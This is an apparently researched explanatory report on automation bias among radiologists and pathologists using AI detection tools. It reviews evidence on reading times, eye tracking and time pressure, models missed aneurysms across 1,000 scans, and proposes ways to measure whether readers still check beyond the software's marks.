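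| Seconds spent on | Without AI | With AI, less hesitation | With AI, less search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the unmarked arteries | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Inspecting marks | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deciding | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Documenting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 150 | 150 |

A reader who saves time by hesitating less still follows every artery and can find an aneurysm that the software left unmarked, but one who halves the search may never see it. Less hesitation can also remove a check, as when a reader quickly dismisses a bulge because the software did not mark it. Drafted reports mainly shorten the documentation, but they may also shorten the search.

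A short reading time does not by itself suggest poor error checking. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, a review, notes that viewing times are generally shorter when search is efficient and decisions are correct. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, notes that researchers usually interpret a long gaze at one spot as a sign of low confidence. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the readers who were most often unsure also tended to take the longest, although this may only reflect their lack of experience.

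With AI, the residents in Munich saved 64 seconds per scan even though they had more doubts about the falsely marked vessels, so less hesitation does not easily explain their shorter reading times. If doubt takes time, they must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by accepting correct marks quickly or by searching less.

Eye tracking can reveal shifts in attention even when the total reading time stays the same. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the average reading took 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% (p = 0.004). *Sharper Screening* wrongly describes this coverage as unchanged.

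### A slower reader who stopped finding unmarked nodules

Radiologists can also check less even when their readings take longer. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from AI. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box. The other 24 had no box or only one in the wrong place. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%.

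On the correctly marked X-rays, the three radiologists took an average of 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes than without them. Their gaze reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They all read with the boxes first, so they may have been slower partly because they were new to the task.

Each cell in the table gives the result without boxes, then with them. The counts follow from the published percentages.

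| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time on correctly marked X-rays, in seconds | 10.2 → 14.6 | 4.4 → 5.2 | 8.6 → 13.2 |
| Lesions found, correct box (96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesions found, no correct box (24) | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| Overall sensitivity | 67.5% → 80.8% | 79.2% → 80.8% | 60.0% → 79.2% |

With the boxes, Radiologist 2 found 16 more of the correctly marked lesions but 14 fewer of the others (2 instead of 16). Overall sensitivity therefore barely changed, and the median reading time on marked X-rays rose slightly. A hospital tracking only these two figures would not have noticed that this radiologist had almost stopped finding lesions without a correct box. Practice could have improved results in the session without boxes, which came later, but the other two radiologists found fewer of these lesions in that session,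 so practice is unlikely to explain Radiologist 2's difference.

This evidence comes from one radiologist in a pilot study, and the main gaze analysis covered only the correctly marked X-rays. It would be useful to know whether Radiologist 2 looked at the 14 lost lesions.

### Experiments that made radiologists hurry

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues also tested speed directly, without AI, by having five radiologists report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at twice that speed. Each radiologist read 12 scans at each speed, and the two sets were of similar difficulty. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five made more major misses at the faster speed.

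The 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from these counts, is about 3 to 30 percentage points, so the experiment gives little idea of how dangerous hurrying is. In the 2015 interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya said a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an average workload, would help confirm the findings.

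Doubling the speed also halved the reading time, whereas the Munich readers saved a quarter of theirs. More importantly, Sokolovskaya's radiologists had to do the same work in less time without help, while AI can take over some of the work, for example by pointing to an aneurysm. Her experiment is therefore a better guide to what happens when a hospital uses the saved time for extra cases. If every reading became 24% shorter, a radiologist could read about 32% more scans in the same hours, but would have no time left for a second look at a doubtful vessel.

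AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective comparison by a researcher named Lazic that found no link between speed and errors. The mean reporting time for CT was 25.8 minutes for scans with a discrepancy in their reports and 25.0 minutes for control scans (p = 0.867). For X-rays, the means were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The radiologists did not know that anyone would study their speed, which is an advantage over an experiment. But the CT comparison included only 27 examinations. If that means 27 in each group, the true mean time for CT scans with a discrepancy could be anywhere from about 8 minutes shorter to 10 minutes longer than for controls.

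Difficult scans take longer and produce more errors. A radiologist who spends 25 minutes on a scan that needed 35 has hurried, but her time looks normal compared with the time for an easier scan. Researchers therefore have to compare reading times on the same scan, or at least on equally difficult ones.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin reviewed the wider debate and found that many articles rested on a few radiologists who had read a limited number of scans. They also noted that slow radiologists often say they are slow because they are more careful, which implies that fast ones are careless. Comparing different radiologists is a poor way to test that claim, because the fastest readers in Munich were also the most experienced.

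### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The CT experiments did not use AI. The closest evidence on whether hurried experts rely more on AI advice comes from an experiment in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed it in more detail.

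Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Doctors need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with estimates from a working program. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown per image for half of the images.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level required for one common test. They counted automation bias when a participant's first estimate, made alone, was correct, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 each.

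The 560 include all the images on which the program was right, so the 7% is not the share of wrong advice that participants followed. If, for example, the program had been on the wrong side of 25% for 4 of the 20 images, participants would have received wrong advice 112 times, and the 38 cases would be 34% of those. Some of the 38 may also have had nothing to do with AI, since a participant who estimates 26% one week may well estimate 24% two weeks later.

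Time pressure seemed to make the errors larger. In the 19 cases with the countdown, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues reported these averages without a significance test. A simple test gives p ≈ 0.19 because the estimates varied so much, so the difference could be due to chance.

There is firmer evidence that participants relied more on the program under time pressure. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the participant's own earlier estimate and the program's. With the countdown, the weight on the participant's estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the program's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance, which runs from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

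Participants' reliance on the program fell by 0.06 on the same scale with each step up in experience (under 5, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15 years). This matches the direction of the Munich and Cologne results, but only two participants had less than five years of experience.

AI still helped overall. Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so hurried participants with AI did better than unhurried participants without it.

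This evidence is indirect for radiology. The pathologists judged a small image as a whole and did not have to search for a lesion, so the experiment could not test the omission error that matters most with aneurysm software, which is missing a lesion because the software did not mark it. The researchers also imposed a time limit and measured reliance on AI, whereas the Munich researchers supplied AI and measured reading time. Experts who rely more on AI when they have to hurry may not rely on it too much when it lets them finish early. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

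### A thousand aneurysm scans

To see how much a loss of checking would matter, suppose radiologists read 1,000 TOF-MRA scans, and 20 of the patients have one aneurysm each. The software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, as in the Munich calculation. It marks about 18.2 of the 20 aneurysms and leaves 1.8 unmarked.

The example also assumes that

- readers accept every correct mark;
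- without AI, they are as likely to find the aneurysms that the software misses as any others;
- fully checking means finding unmarked aneurysms as often as without AI;
- weakened checking cuts that catch rate by the same proportion as in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, where it fell from 71% to 39%.

With weakened checking, the average Munich reader, who had a sensitivity of 88% without AI, would catch 88% × 39 ÷ 71 ≈ 48% of unmarked aneurysms. The table gives the expected number of patients, out of 20, whose aneurysm the reader misses. The other two columns use the sensitivities of the Munich residents and neuroradiologists.

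| | Resident (69%) | Average reader (88%) | Neuroradiologist (94%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| With AI, full checking | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| With AI, weakened checking | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With AI, no checking | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The average reader misses fewer aneurysms with AI even if she never looks beyond the software's marks, because the software alone is more sensitive than she is. A hospital that counted only total misses would see them fall from 2.4 to 1.8 and might conclude that its radiologists were still looking beyond the marks. Neuroradiologists, however, would miss more aneurysms than they did without AI if they stopped checking.

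If the software's sensitivity were below about 77%, an average reader who checked less carefully would also miss more aneurysms with AI than without it. At the 72.6% sensitivity reported for an older version of mdbrain, this reader would miss 2.8 aneurysms with AI, compared with 2.4 without it.

The assumption about correct marks also affects the result. In Munich, the software marked every aneurysm, but the nine readers together found only 97% of them. If readers in the example also missed 3% of the marked aneurysms, an average reader who did no checking would miss 2.3 aneurysms, almost as many as without AI.

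However, unmarked aneurysms are probably harder to see than most. If the average reader working alone could find only half of them, full checking would leave 0.9 missed instead of 0.2. The radiologist's check would then be less useful, but still worthwhile.

The reading time and the number of extra scans also depend on the reader. Saving 64 seconds on each of the 1,000 scans would save residents about 18 hours. The software would falsely mark about 162 of the 980 healthy patients. If each of these patients had one mark as convincing as those in Munich, the residents responded as they did there, and no senior radiologist overruled them, the residents would recommend about 65 additional MRI scans.

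With AI, the residents would save about 16 minutes of reading time for each additional MRI. Reading those 65 scans at their AI-assisted speed would take 3 of the 18 hours saved, not counting scanner time. They would also find 4 to 6 more patients with aneurysms than without AI, or one more patient for roughly every 11 to 15 additional MRIs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of these aneurysms doctors would treat.

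The 18-hour saving is also the most doubtful number in the example. Every scan that the Munich residents read with AI had a mark, but about 820 of the 1,000 scans in the example have none. If residents saved time only on the marked scans, they would save about 3 hours, and reading the additional MRIs would take nearly all of it. If they also saved 64 seconds on each unmarked scan, most of the saving would come from scans where the software marked nothing, and an obvious explanation would be that they searched those scans less thoroughly.

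For neuroradiologists, the same calculation gives a saving of about 10 hours and no additional MRI scans, because false marks did not lead them to recommend more. AI saves them less time and helps them detect fewer additional aneurysms than it does for residents, and they would lose more if they stopped checking for errors.

### Measuring time and checking together

To tell harmless time savings from harmful ones, researchers need to report reading times separately for scans with correct marks, scans with false marks, correctly unmarked scans and scans with a lesion that the software missed. For each group, they should compare the same reader's times on the same scans with and without AI. A reader who saves 40 seconds when the mark is correct and none when the software missed an aneurysm is using the software well, but equal savings in both cases would be more worrying.

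Averages over all cases can easily hide a change that occurs only when the AI is wrong. Hall quotes the researchers in the NHS mammography experiment as saying that the readers' gaze changed measurably only in those cases.

Reading time does not show where the reader looked, so researchers also have to measure how readers search unmarked regions. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* describes a method that would suit TOF-MRA, because it follows the reader through a stack of slices. The researchers recorded the reader's gaze position and the slice on the screen 60 times a second. This let them separate search errors from misses in which the reader had looked at the lesion. They also calculated how much of the liver's volume the gaze had covered. The equivalent in an aneurysm experiment would be the share of each artery that the reader viewed, with and without a mark elsewhere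 on the scan.

Measuring how much of an image readers look at cannot replace counting the lesions they find. In the chest X-ray research reviewed in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, observers covered more of the image than a random computer scan after the first ten seconds, but the additional coverage did not significantly affect how many nodules they found.

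The most direct measure of checking is the share of planted errors that readers catch. Researchers could take scans with confirmed aneurysms, remove the AI's mark from some, and have each reader assess those scans with and without AI, in balanced order. The catch rate with AI divided by the catch rate without it shows how much of the reader's own checking remains. This ratio was 39 ÷ 71, or 55%, in the NHS experiment. In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, it was 32 ÷ 41, or 78%, across the three radiologists, but 2 ÷ 16, or 13%, for Radiologist 2.

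The errors should also be rare. *The message matters* cites laboratory studies showing that people overlook a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Readers who encounter a missed aneurysm in every fifth scan will probably stay more alert than those who encounter one in several hundred. But rare errors require a longer experiment. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 88% to 48%, researchers would need about 20 readings of unmarked aneurysms in each condition. If one scan in 100 contained an unmarked aneurysm, ten readers would each have to read 200 scans per condition, which would take each reader about 8 hours at 150 seconds a scan. A careful study would need more readings, because readings by the same person are not independent.

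Those ten readers would all have to come from one level of experience. To compare residents with neuroradiologists, researchers would need a second group and a direct test of the difference between the groups. They should also publish each reader's time saved beside the change in that reader's catch rate for unmarked aneurysms. If the readers who save the most time also have the largest drop in catch rate, a hospital could use unusually fast readings to decide whose checking to test, but if the two are unrelated, it would have to test everyone.
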